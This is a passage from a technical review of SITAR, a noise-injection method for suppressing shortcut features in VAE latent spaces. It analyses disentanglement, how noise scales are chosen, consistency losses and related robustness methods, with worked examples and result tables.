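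Locatello and colleagues' experiments suggest that such success is hard to repeat reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. One successful β-VAE is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will work on another dataset, and anyone using SITAR should inspect models trained with several seeds.

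They also found that a stronger penalty generally made the randomly sampled latent values less correlated with one another but made the encoder's means more correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly. This matters for SITAR because it computes v from the means. At high β, some of colour's correlation with the label could show up in the scores of other dimensions, which would then receive noise they don't need.

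#### Shortcuts are correlated with core features

Most tests of disentanglement use artificial datasets whose properties vary independently. In shortcut problems, however, the shortcut and the core feature both correlate with the label, and so usually with each other. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) shows that this correlation favours entangled representations in autoencoders. A VAE's latent distribution treats the dimensions as independent, so if colour and shape were correlated in the training data but had one dimension each, the model would generate some combinations too often and others too rarely. The paper proves that when the true properties are correlated, a model of this kind can match the data distribution perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

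They then trained thousands of models on images in which one pair of properties was correlated. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle and measured how hard it was to separate the two in the latent representation.

| Correlation between size and angle | Entanglement score of the pair | Median score of uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
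| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The same pattern was much weaker in two other datasets, where scores for the strongly correlated pair were 0.17 against 0.13 in one and 0.20 against 0.16 in the other. When the correlation was strong, one latent dimension typically followed the main trend, in which size and angle changed together, and another captured the smaller deviations from it. The problem did not show up in standard disentanglement scores averaged over all properties.

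For SITAR, the worst outcome would be an axis that follows the main trend in the training data. If the training set contained blond women and men with other hair colours, such an axis would run from one group to the other and change gender and hair together. It would also have the highest correlation with the label, so the noise would suppress the core feature, hair colour, along with the shortcut, gender. The rebuilt CelebA faces from Pal and colleagues suggest that this didn't happen to a serious degree, but that is a judgement by eye. They attribute SITAR's weaker results on Waterbirds, when trained on raw pixels, to backgrounds that are hard to disentangle.

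A little extra information helps considerably. Träuble and colleagues used 100 images labelled for the two correlated properties to find the two entangled dimensions and replace them with predictions of those properties, which reduced the score in the strongly correlated case from 0.38 to 0.17. They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single property, without specifying which, and these models often reached a perfect disentanglement score despite the correlation. Neighbouring video frames might supply such pairs. But someone who can label 100 images for the shortcut could also use them to estimate a signal CAV, which does not require the shortcut to lie on an axis.

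### More than two classes

SITAR's formula treats the class label as a single number. With two classes this is harmless, because swapping 0 and 1 changes only the sign of the correlation, which the absolute value removes. With more classes, the result depends on the arbitrary order in which they are numbered.

Suppose three equally common classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a latent dimension is 1 for pictures of climbing and 0 for the other two classes. This dimension identifies climbing perfectly. If climbing is class 1, the dimension's correlation with the label is exactly zero, so it gets no noise. If climbing is class 2, the correlation is 0.87.

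Pal and colleagues also apply SITAR to BAR, a set of action photographs with six classes, each of which tends to appear with a particular background. But their definition of v uses a real-valued label, which has no natural meaning for six kinds of action.

A score for several classes should not depend on how the classes are numbered. One candidate is the correlation ratio, the square root of the share of a dimension's variance that lies between the class averages. It equals |corr(μⱼ, y)| when there are two classes, and in the climbing example it is 1 under any numbering. Another candidate is to correlate the dimension with membership in each class in turn and take the largest value. Both would remove the dependence on numbering but would not help to distinguish a shortcut from a core feature.

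### Other sources of the missing information

#### A description of the task

SupER, a method by Liu and colleagues, identifies the relevant parts of an image using the name of a broader category that covers all the classes, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, produces a heatmap of the image regions that fit this word. SupER splits the latent dimensions of a β-VAE into two groups and trains a separate classifier on each. An extra loss makes the first classifier's heatmap match CLIP's and the second's match the remaining regions. At test time, SupER uses only the first classifier and so ignores the second group of dimensions.

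The dimensions in the second part would be natural candidates for noise. This would resolve the ambiguity between the bird task and the background task, since the word "bird" applies to only one of them. But heatmaps identify only locations in an image, so the approach should work better for backgrounds than for a digit's colour, which occupies the same pixels as its shape.

#### Images that contradict the shortcut

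Li and colleagues look for training images whose representations are closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. In their simplified model of the data, the core feature always equals the label, −1 or +1. The shortcut has size B and has the same sign as the label in a fraction ρ of the images. An image whose shortcut contradicts its label is closer to the wrong class average if B²(2ρ − 1) > 1. For ρ = 0.9, the shortcut has to be at least about 12% larger than the core feature.

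The method uses the images that contradict the shortcut to estimate what each class average would be without it. For noise injection, one could instead take the difference between these images and the rest of their class. This would be a signal CAV computed within one class, and it would not require labels for the property.

Instead of SITAR's assumption, this approach assumes that the shortcut dominates the representation. It also cannot work if no training image contradicts the shortcut, as in the CelebA experiment. Wrong labels are also a problem. The simplified model has none, but in ColorMNIST a quarter of the labels contradict the digit's shape, so an image near the wrong class average may have an unusual colour, a wrong label or both.

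#### Sensitivity of a trained classifier

*Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation* ranks directions by their effect on an existing classifier. An image generator first learns ten adjustable factors without labels for them. The user then varies one factor at a time while keeping the class fixed, and measures how much the classifier's accuracy changes. Unlike SITAR's score, this measures which factors the classifier relies on.

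On German traffic signs, varying the most influential factor changed accuracy on generated images by 22.9 percentage points. Training on extra generated images covering the factor's whole range cut this to 4.1 points. The factor seemed to correspond to the size of the sign, but on real photographs the accuracy gap between signs of different sizes fell only from 3.3 to 2.8 points. For a second factor, which seemed to correspond to lighting, the gap on real photographs grew from 2.1 to 3.3 points.

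When the researchers used images labelled for size or lighting to select the factor, the gaps fell to 1.4 and 1.7 points. In both cases the best factor was not the one that had looked right. Even a few labelled examples are therefore useful for checking a direction found without them.

#### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders supply many candidate directions, mostly for language models. They express a network's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the activations when it is active.

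Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, note that practitioners use the encoder vector to detect a concept and the decoder vector to steer a model. This resembles the difference between separating weights and signal CAVs. The decoder vector is the better choice for noise injection because it describes how the representation changes when the property appears. The paper's training method fixes the inner product of the two vectors at 1, which links them but does not make them parallel.

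Brzozowski and Chung use a benchmark that resembles the shortcut problem. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from the features, using training data in which profession is correlated with gender. The test then sets the features identified as carrying gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data. Their training method improved the score at every sparsity level for the small language model Pythia 160M, but for Gemma 2 2B it did so only when more than about 110 features were active at once.

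The test deletes features instead of training with noise on them, so it shows only that some dictionaries isolate a shortcut better than others. Choosing the features still requires knowing that gender is the unwanted property. Standard sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds also often learn substantially different features. A direction chosen from one dictionary may have no close match in the next, so its effect on the representation needs checking, just as a CAV's does.

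## Setting the noise scale for each dimension

After choosing what the classifier should ignore, the user has to decide how much noise to add to each dimension. The relative amounts matter because noise also weakens the features that the classifier should use.

For a linear classifier with weights w and noise with covariance Σ, the penalty is proportional to wᵀΣw. SITAR uses a diagonal covariance, so it penalises each axis separately. To target a direction that is not an axis, such as a CAV, the user can set Σ = α²hhᵀ, where h has unit length. The penalty is then proportional to α²(w·h)², which is zero when w is orthogonal to h.

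Diagonal noise cannot single out a direction h that doesn't lie along an axis. Suppose h is (0.8, 0.6) and α is 1. Keeping only the diagonal of hhᵀ leaves variances of 0.64 and 0.36 on the two axes. The penalty is then 0.54 for unit weights along h and 0.46 for unit weights at right angles to it, so the noise barely targets h.

### A worked example

Suppose colour, shape and the label each take the values −1 and +1. Colour has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and shape has 0.5, as perfect coordinates would in ColorMNIST. Colour and shape are independent given the label, so their correlation with each other is 0.4. A linear model predicts the label as w_c × colour + w_s × shape and minimises the squared error. SITAR's label-correlation rule sets v to (0.8, 0.5).

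Noise adds α²(0.64 w_c² + 0.25 w_s²) to the average squared error, and the consistency term adds λ times the same amount. The total penalty is therefore

a (0.64 w_c² + 0.25 w_s²), with a = (1 + λ) α²

Setting the derivatives of the full loss to zero gives two equations:

(1 + 0.64a) w_c + 0.4 w_s = 0.8

0.4 w_c + (1 + 0.25a) w_s = 0.5

| a | Colour weight | Shape weight | Feature that decides when they disagree |
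|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.214 | Colour |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.265 | Colour |
| 3.5 | 0.220 | 0.220 | Neither |
| 11 | 0.093 | 0.123 | Shape |

The weights change gradually as a increases, but the accuracy jumps at a = 3.5. Below that value, the model makes the same predictions as the colour rule and gets 10% on the OOD test. Above it, the model follows shape and gets 75%. When the noise is still too weak to change the predictions, the weights show whether it has begun to work, but the accuracy does not.

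For two features like these, the switch happens at a = 1 + 1/(v_c v_s). Since no correlation exceeds 1, the switch never happens below a = 2. If both features get the same amount of noise, it never happens, because colour's weight stays larger at every noise level. With very strong noise, colour's weight approaches 1.6 times shape's weight.

If the two correlations are swapped, so that shape has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and colour 0.5, ordinary training already produces a classifier that follows shape. Adding noise according to the label-correlation rule, with a = 11, changes the weights to 0.093 for shape and 0.123 for colour, which makes the classifier follow colour, the shortcut.

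Even in the favourable case, the model still gives colour some weight. As a grows, colour's weight approaches 0.625 times that of shape, because shape receives noise too. If only colour received noise, the weights at a = 11 would be 0.076 for colour and 0.470 for shape. A sharper rule would come closer to this. For example, squaring the correlations before using them as v lowers the limiting ratio from 0.625 to 0.24.

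If the latent dimensions are uncorrelated with one another and have unit variance, a dimension with correlation v gets weight v/(1 + av²). This weight is largest at v = 1/√a, which is about 0.30 for a = 11. With a = 11, dimensions with correlations of 0.8 and 0.11 both get a weight of about 0.10. Strong noise under this rule gives the most weight to moderately correlated dimensions, while for a ≤ 1 the most correlated dimension still gets the largest weight.

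The rule also favours features that occupy several dimensions. If the encoder spreads shape evenly over four axes, each axis has a correlation of 0.25 with the label, and the noise variance along the shape direction falls to a quarter. The classifier then switches to shape at about a = 1.6 instead of 3.5. When colour matches only 70% of the training labels, the example with one axis per feature predicts that the classifier would follow colour above a = 6. With shape spread over four axes, it predicts that the classifier always follows shape, which fits SITAR's success in that test.

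### The α sweep and the isotropic control

Pal and colleagues varied α on ColorMNIST while keeping β at 2. OOD accuracy was about 10% at very small α, as with ERM, then rose with α and levelled off at about 65–70%. They conclude that any non-zero α activates the penalty and shifts the classifier's sensitivity away from colour.

The penalty also matters in the worked example, but accuracy seems to improve only once the weight on shape exceeds the weight on colour. With λ = 10, a equals 11α², so the threshold of 3.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.56. With λ = 0 and α = 1, a is 1, well below the threshold, which fits the finding that SITAR without the consistency term performs like ERM. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because SITAR uses cross-entropy and a non-linear classifier. The levelling off is also expected, since more noise shrinks both weights without changing which one is larger.

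In another test, Pal and colleagues replaced v with 1 on every dimension, again with β = 2 and α = 1. OOD accuracy stayed near that of ERM, whereas targeted noise reached about 70%. The isotropic noise had a variance of 1 on the colour axis, roughly twice the 0.52 of the targeted noise. Strong noise on the shortcut is therefore not enough if the core features receive just as much.

However, the comparison did not hold the total noise constant. Isotropic noise adds a variance of 1 on each of ten dimensions, for a total of 10. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the label sum to at most 1, so the targeted noise has a total variance of at most about 1. At α = 1, the isotropic noise may have obscured the digit's shape. A fairer control would give both versions the same total variance, or vary the strength of the isotropic noise as well.

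### When the noise is too small to hide anything

In the first version of the SITAR paper, the strength of the consistency penalty, λα², ranges from 10 down to 0.001.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | α | λ | λα² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue from several hospitals) | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds | 32 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |

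On Waterbirds, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.01 on a dimension whose spread is about 1. If the background coordinate were −1 for land and +1 for water, the noise would have to be at least 200 standard deviations from zero to turn one into the other. Noise this small removes practically no information from the representation used to compute the prediction loss, so it can work only as a penalty on the classifier's slope. The encoder's random sampling probably disturbs the representation more, but it affects the clean and noisy copies equally, so it adds nothing to their difference.

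Only the ColorMNIST setting exceeds the minimum of a = 2 from the worked example. A weaker penalty can still matter if the shortcut and the core feature always agree in training, as they do in the CelebA and Waterbirds training sets. If colour and shape were identical in every training image, the prediction error would depend only on the sum of their weights, and even a tiny penalty would determine how the model divides that sum. With colour and shape noise variances in the ratio 0.64 to 0.25, the best solution gives shape 2.56 times the weight of colour for any a above zero.

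This effect occurs only if the scores differ even though the features coincide, for example because the core feature occupies more dimensions. Training also has to last long enough, because the force that moves weight from one feature to the other is proportional to a. At λα² = 0.001, training could easily stop before the penalty has had much effect.

How α was chosen may have contributed to these small values. In the first version, Pal and colleagues selected settings by class-balanced accuracy on validation images without group labels. For CelebA and Waterbirds, those images contain only the combinations seen in training, so ignoring the shortcut doesn't improve a classifier's accuracy on them. On ColorMNIST, a classifier would even score higher by using the colour rule if the validation images resembled the training images.

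### When the encoder outgrows the noise

The encoder can shrink SITAR's penalty by scaling up a latent coordinate, because the noise does not scale with it. If the encoder multiplies the colour coordinate by k, the coordinate's correlation with the label stays the same, so v and the noise do too. The classifier can then divide its colour weight by k and give the same output on clean images, while the penalty falls by a factor of k².

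The β-VAE's penalty opposes this because it includes ½βμ² for every dimension. In the worked example with a = 11, a model that kept its original colour weight of 0.714 would have a noise penalty of about 3.6 on colour. Minimising the sum of the two penalties gives a best k of about 1.4 for β = 2, which reduces the noise penalty by a factor of about 1.9. For β = 0.1, the best k is about 2.9 and the reduction is a factor of about 8.5. This estimate ignores image reconstruction and overstates the final stretch, because stretching helps less as the classifier relies less on colour. Even so, a low β lets the model avoid much more of the noise penalty.

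Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, observed the same process in a text generator. They trained an encoder jointly with a decoder that received noisy latents and a diffusion model that learned to remove noise from latents. Without noise on the decoder's input, the variance of the latent coordinates collapsed towards zero, and adding noise made it grow. The diffusion loss limited this growth because it rises with the square of the latents' size. At a noise level of 4, the latents could no longer grow enough for accurate decoding. Mauve, a score for how closely generated texts resemble real ones, fell from 89.1 at level 3 to 0.4 at level 4. The task and the isotropic noise differ from SITAR's, but the experiment shows that a jointly trained encoder responds to noise by changing scale.

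To detect this failure, the user can track the ratio of the noise, αvⱼ, to the standard deviation of μⱼ. If the ratio falls while vⱼ stays steady, the encoder is outgrowing the noise. One remedy is to freeze the encoder. Another is to make the noise proportional to each dimension's spread:

noise on dimension j = α vⱼ sd(μⱼ) eⱼ

Gradients should flow through sd(μⱼ) here, although SITAR rightly stops them at vⱼ. If the code treated sd(μⱼ) as a constant, each update would still favour a larger coordinate, and the noise would grow only at the next step. The encoder would then keep enlarging the coordinate without any lasting benefit.

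Scaling noise by spread also makes noise levels comparable between dimensions. *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (2026) compared detectors of unusual particle collisions on noisy latents. Under isotropic noise, the simplest distance-based detectors looked the most fragile. The paper attributes this to the noise model, which puts most of the noise energy into directions in which ordinary collisions hardly vary. With noise matched to the spread of each direction, only the detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions with little variation, remained fragile.

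### When the classifier reads the shortcut elsewhere

Noise on the main colour axis does little if the classifier can detect colour from other dimensions. A single dimension weakly correlated with colour is not a problem for a linear classifier. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the dimension otherwise varies independently of the label. Its v is 0.24, so its noise variance is 0.058, compared with 0.64 on the main axis. But to respond equally strongly to colour, the classifier needs a weight 3.3 times as large, which multiplies the penalty by 11, to 0.64.

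Noise injection is less effective when several dimensions carry copies of the same feature, because their noise is independent and partly averages out. If the classifier reads colour equally from n such dimensions, the penalty falls by a factor of n. No linear classifier can reduce it further. For unit-variance dimensions, an output that uses n dimensions and has covariance κ with the label has a penalty of at least aκ²/n. Spreading a feature across more dimensions therefore reduces the effect of the noise on it, whether it is a core feature or a shortcut.

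Scaling the noise by correlation can leave a non-linear classifier unaffected. Suppose one dimension is 0 for green images and either −1 or +1, equally often, for red ones. Its correlation with the label is zero, so it receives no noise, but a small neural network can read the colour from its absolute value. Because SITAR's classifier sends gradients to the encoder, joint training could in principle produce such a code. The penalty on the autoencoder and the need to rebuild the image make this less likely but do not rule it out.

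A classifier can use a shortcut even when only a faint copy of it remains, as happened with a rival method, Chroma-VAE. This method splits the latent dimensions into a shortcut part and a core part and classifies images by their nearest neighbours in the core part. Pal and colleagues found that most of its robustness disappeared when they replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. They explain that the core part still contained the shortcut at a reduced scale. The reduced shortcut had little effect on the distances between images, but a classifier with learned weights could scale it up again.

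If colour has leaked into other dimensions, moving only the main colour coordinate hardly changes the logits, but recolouring the image and encoding it again changes them a lot, because this shifts every dimension that carries colour. Fixing this requires a better-separated representation or noise on more directions, since a larger α leaves the relative noise levels unchanged.

### Scores estimated from small batches

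SITAR recomputes v for every batch, and in a small batch a dimension can correlate with the label by chance. For a dimension unrelated to the label, the average absolute correlation in a batch of n images is about 0.8/√n. This is about 0.07 for a batch of 128, the size Pal and colleagues report for their experiments with pretrained encoders, and about 0.2 for a batch of 16.

The penalty depends on v², which averages about 0.008 by chance at batch size 128. On ColorMNIST, the colour dimension's v² is 0.52, about 65 times larger, so the error hardly matters. For a shortcut with a true correlation of 0.2, v² is only about 5 times the chance level. At batch size 16, chance alone would add more noise to every dimension than that correlation adds to the shortcut's dimension. Class imbalance makes the estimate worse. In a batch of 128 Waterbirds images, only about 30 show waterbirds, and weighting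 the classes equally raises the chance level to about 0.08.

This problem is easy to recognise because the scores jump from batch to batch, and shuffling the labels within a batch produces scores of similar size. To reduce the noise, the user can average the signed correlations over recent batches before taking absolute values. Subtracting the chance level from v² and setting negative results to zero removes most of the remaining noise on irrelevant dimensions.

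### Measuring the covariance

An alternative to scoring axes is to measure how the representation changes when the unwanted property changes, and give the noise the same covariance as those changes. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, did this for a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. They passed clean and modified copies of the training images through the network and computed the covariance of the differences between their activations. They then froze the layers that produced these activations and retrained the later ones on clean images, adding noise with this covariance to the activations.

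The controls used either only the diagonal of the covariance matrix or equal noise on every unit. All three kinds of noise had the same average variance per unit, whereas the isotropic control for SITAR was not matched in this way. The table gives accuracy on modified test images with noise in the second convolutional layer.

| Modification | Full covariance | Diagonal only | Equal noise | No noise |
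|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |

For rotation and blur, setting a separate noise level for each unit barely helped, because these modifications change many units together and diagonal noise cannot reproduce that pattern. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, and that per-dimension scales are useful only if the representation already encodes the unwanted property along individual axes. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the encoder could not weaken the noise's effect by enlarging its activations.

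More noise sometimes lowered accuracy. For moderate motion blur, accuracy was 70% with a variance of 0.5 per unit and 64% with 2.0. Full covariance sometimes did worse than diagonal noise. Against moderately strong adversarial attacks, with noise in the first layer, accuracy was 56% with diagonal noise and 49% with full covariance. Noise shaped by one natural modification, such as rotation, rarely helped against a different one, so the user needs examples of the specific change the classifier should ignore.

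For a shortcut, this recipe needs the average outer product of the raw differences instead of their covariance. A covariance subtracts the mean difference, so if a timestamp moved every representation by exactly the same vector, the covariance would be zero and training would add no noise along that vector. The average outer product keeps that direction, and for a constant shift it equals hhᵀ from the start of this section, up to scale.

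*A Simple Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Li, 2021) used a covariance that needs no modified copies. The aim was to train on images from several sources, such as photographs and drawings, and perform well on a new one. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the features already gave results comparable to the best methods of the time. The fuller version draws noise from the covariance of the features within each class, estimated with a moving average during training.

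Within-class noise is the wrong choice for a shortcut that is closely tied to the label. In the worked example, colour has a within-class variance of 0.36 and shape 0.75, so shape would receive about twice as much noise as colour. If the shortcut predicted the label perfectly, it would not vary within a class and would receive no noise. The approach in *A Simple Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* therefore suits properties that vary between sources while the class stays the same.

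### Learning the noise scale

Learning the noise scales by minimising the ordinary loss gives the wrong result, because noise on a feature raises the loss more if the classifier relies on that feature more. In the worked example, the unpenalised weights are 0.714 for colour and 0.214 for shape. If training divided a fixed amount of noise between them to minimise the loss, it would put all of it on shape. Without a fixed total, it would remove the noise altogether.

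In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) fed random numbers into a network through trainable weights, so the network could learn to reduce the noise. They varied the initial strength of these weights. Very weak noise had almost no effect. With moderate noise, the network shrank the weights during training and became more robust to random noise in its inputs. Stronger noise made the loss rise sharply at first, but training recovered and produced the most robust networks. With even stronger noise, the network could no longer learn. An α sweep should therefore cover a wide range, although this experiment tested resistance to random disturbances rather than to shortcuts.

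Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, prevent the noise from vanishing by penalising the information that the noisy representation keeps about the input. The network multiplies its activations by random noise and sets the noise level separately for each input. Its loss is cross-entropy plus a weighted estimate of this information. The noise should then remove whatever does not help to predict the label.

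This works for what Achille and Soatto call nuisances, which by their definition do not predict the label, but shortcuts do predict it in the training data. In ColorMNIST, colour alone provides about 0.53 bits of information about the label and shape about 0.19, and each takes one bit to transmit. If the penalty let only one through, the network would keep colour and hide shape.

A different objective can even reward noise along the directions that the classifier uses. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, learn a full covariance Σ = LLᵀ for noise before the last layer and keep the noise on at test time. They prove that, for two classes, the extra probability of error under an attack is at most

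Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw)

where Δ limits how far the attack can move the noise-free output. Their loss therefore rewards a large wᵀΣw, the quantity that shortcut suppression tries to reduce. A penalty on the squared size of the weights and the covariance stops both from growing without limit.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack was 71.4% when the noise had a full covariance matrix, 55.9% when the matrix was diagonal and 3.9% without the defence. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Eustratiadis and colleagues call the diagonal version isotropic, although its variances can differ between dimensions. When they trained the noise only after fixing the network's weights, accuracy under attack fell from 71.4% to 41.6%, so a little under half of the benefit came from training the two together.

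*Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025) also reports that a trainable noise covariance can improve accuracy, in a classifier built from coupled differential equations. Unequal variances in this classifier indicate that the trained model tolerates more variation in some directions than in others. They could help show which features a classifier relies on, but they do not identify which of those features are shortcuts.

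To suppress a shortcut, the noise covariance Σ has to come from outside the optimisation, as with SITAR's detached correlations or measured changes in the representation. Eustratiadis and colleagues' loss would not suppress it even with the sign of its reward reversed, because training could then lower the loss by shrinking Σ or turning it away from the classifier's weights, and the classifier could keep using the shortcut.

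## Choosing and weighting the consistency term

On ColorMNIST, the prediction loss alone still favours colour over shape, even when noise blurs the colour. The consistency term depends only on how much the noise changes the logits, so any reliance on colour raises it, even if the prediction stays correct.

Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2018) measured the two effects separately in *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and randomly altered the brightness, contrast and colour of the images. Their distance penalty compares the clean and altered versions of an image in the network's later layers and logits. The table gives the test error.

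| Training | Unaltered test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 18.8% | 23.2% |
| Altered images only | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| Clean and altered images in pairs | 18.3% | 20.2% |
| Pairs plus distance penalty | 17.6% | 19.8% |

Most of the improvement on altered images came from training on such images, and the penalty added only 0.4 points. In speech recognition, the penalty sometimes mattered far more. On one dataset, when a second voice talked over the first, the character error rate was 91.5% after ordinary training, 32.0% after training on pairs and 14.1% with the penalty. But on another dataset, the penalty raised the error on telephone-quality recordings from 64.7% to 73.0%.

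### Why it can need fewer training examples

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, proved that a consistency term can make better use of the same altered examples than ordinary training on them. Their main result concerns linear regression with N examples, d input dimensions and label noise of variance σ². The alterations change the inputs along d_aug independent directions. The average excess error is then

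with the consistency term: (d − d_aug) σ² / N

with training on altered examples: (d − d_aug + d′) σ² / N

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the alterations. The consistency term removes the altered directions from the problem, so the model has fewer weights to estimate. Ordinary training on a limited number of altered examples still has to learn that those weights should be zero. With 30 dimensions, 25 of them altered, it could need up to six times as many examples for the same error.

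The proof assumes that the true relation is linear, that the alterations leave the expected label unchanged, and that the data determine a unique solution. It also treats the consistency term as an exact constraint, which corresponds to an infinite λ, and measures the error on the training inputs and their altered copies.

Yang and colleagues then trained on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images. With one altered copy per image, accuracy was 70.1% with the consistency term and 67.9% without it. With 15 copies, the gap shrank to 1.0 percentage point, which suggests that the term may help mainly when altered examples are scarce.

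Adding noise along ColorMNIST's colour axis breaks the assumption about labels, because colour predicts the label in the training data. For such cases, Yang and colleagues proved that λ must be finite. With the best λ, the excess error still falls to zero as N grows, whereas training on altered examples leaves some excess error however large N gets. This is because the consistency method pairs each label only with its original input, while augmentation also pairs it with altered inputs that it no longer fits. SITAR computes its prediction loss on the noisy copy, so this second guarantee does not apply to it. The guarantee would not help against a shortcut, because it concerns error on data like the training data, where using colour is correct.

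### Earlier forms of the term

Zheng and colleagues' stability training used random pixel noise of fixed strength. Other researchers applied similar penalties to unlabelled images, since the consistency term needs no label. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (Osada, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, the Π-model, which penalises the squared difference between the outputs for two randomly altered copies of an input. Virtual adversarial training replaces the random change with the small change that most affects the output.

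Osada and colleagues moved that search into a latent space. Their method encodes an image with a generative model, looks for the most harmful shift of the latent representation, decodes the shifted representation into a new image and passes it to the classifier. They wanted to reach larger changes than a search around the original pixels allows. In SITAR, by contrast, the classifier takes the latent representation as input, and the noise is random.

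Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived a similar objective, TRADES, for defence against adversarial examples. They split the error under attack into mistakes on clean inputs and correct predictions that a small change could overturn. TRADES uses the prediction loss to reduce the mistakes and a worst-case consistency term to reduce the fragile predictions.

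*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) introduced DiGN, which returned to random noise but varied its strength. For each image, the training code draws a standard deviation uniformly between 0 and a maximum, then adds Gaussian pixel noise of that size. The variation should stop the network from adapting to a single noise level.

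| Method | Input to the prediction loss | Outputs compared | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | Clean | Probabilities (features for image ranking) | Random, fixed strength |
| Virtual adversarial training | Clean | Probabilities | Worst case within a small radius |
| TRADES | Clean | Probabilities | Worst case within a set radius |
| DiGN | Clean | Probabilities | Random, varying strength |
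| SITAR | Noisy | Logits | Random, scaled per latent axis |

### Logits, probabilities or hidden features

Most of these methods compare probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small noise, this choice adds little to what noisy training already does. To see why, let f be the clean logits, d the shift that the noise causes, and p the clean probabilities. Define A(f) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ), so that log pₖ = fₖ − A(f). Then

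KL(clean ‖ noisy) = A(f + d) − A(f) − p·d

The first derivatives of A are the probabilities p, and its second derivatives form the matrix H from the earlier derivation. Expanding A(f + d) to second order cancels the other terms and leaves

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ H d

Averaged over SITAR's noise, this is ½ α² Σᵢ vᵢ² Jᵢᵀ H Jᵢ, the Jacobian term of the noisy prediction loss. Adding a KL term with weight λ therefore multiplies that Jacobian term by 1 + λ, but the result still fades as the classifier becomes confident. The squared logit difference does not fade, because it contains no H. When the predicted class has probability 0.99, a KL term would need a weight of about 1,010 to match a squared-logit term with λ = 10, based on the ratio in the earlier table.

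The squared difference between probabilities shrinks even faster than the KL divergence as the classifier becomes more confident. The probabilities change by about H d, so H appears twice in the squared penalty. At a probability of 0.99, this penalty is about 25 times smaller than the KL divergence.

If strong noise turns a confident prediction into an equally confident wrong one, the KL divergence is large. The case for using logits in the consistency term is therefore strongest when the noise is small and the shortcut predicts the training labels almost perfectly, as in SITAR's Waterbirds experiment.

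Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis derived the same small-noise formula for pixel noise. They also state that the formula's matrix equals the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input. That is true for a piecewise linear network away from its kinks, but for a curved network the matrix leaves out the curvature term discussed earlier.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared several distances in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* and recommended the squared ℓ2 distance between logits, which SITAR uses. Their theoretical bound contains the sum of absolute differences between probabilities. They replaced probabilities with logits to strengthen the gradients, and absolute differences with squares because the absolute value has no derivative at zero. Their recommendation therefore rests more on practical reasons and experiments than on the bound.

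A minor drawback of comparing logits is that the squared difference penalises raising all logits by the same amount, which changes no probability. Subtracting each output's average logit from its logits before the comparison removes this penalty. A large λ can also make the classifier underconfident, because halving every logit cuts the consistency term to a quarter without changing the predicted class.

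#### Comparing hidden features

A consistency term can also compare activations inside the network. If the noise does not change any feature in a layer, it does not change the logits computed from that layer. But the logits can stay the same even when the features change, because later layers can cancel the change, so requiring the features to match is stricter than necessary. In SITAR, the features to compare would be the classifier's hidden units. Comparing z with z̄ would be useless, since their difference is the injected noise regardless of the classifier.

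Applying the penalty to hidden features also lets a network easily lower it without becoming less sensitive. The network can shrink the activations and enlarge the next layer's weights by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged. Salazar and colleagues added cosine similarity to the squared distance, and such shrinking does not change the cosine. This is less of a problem for logits because the prediction loss depends on their size.

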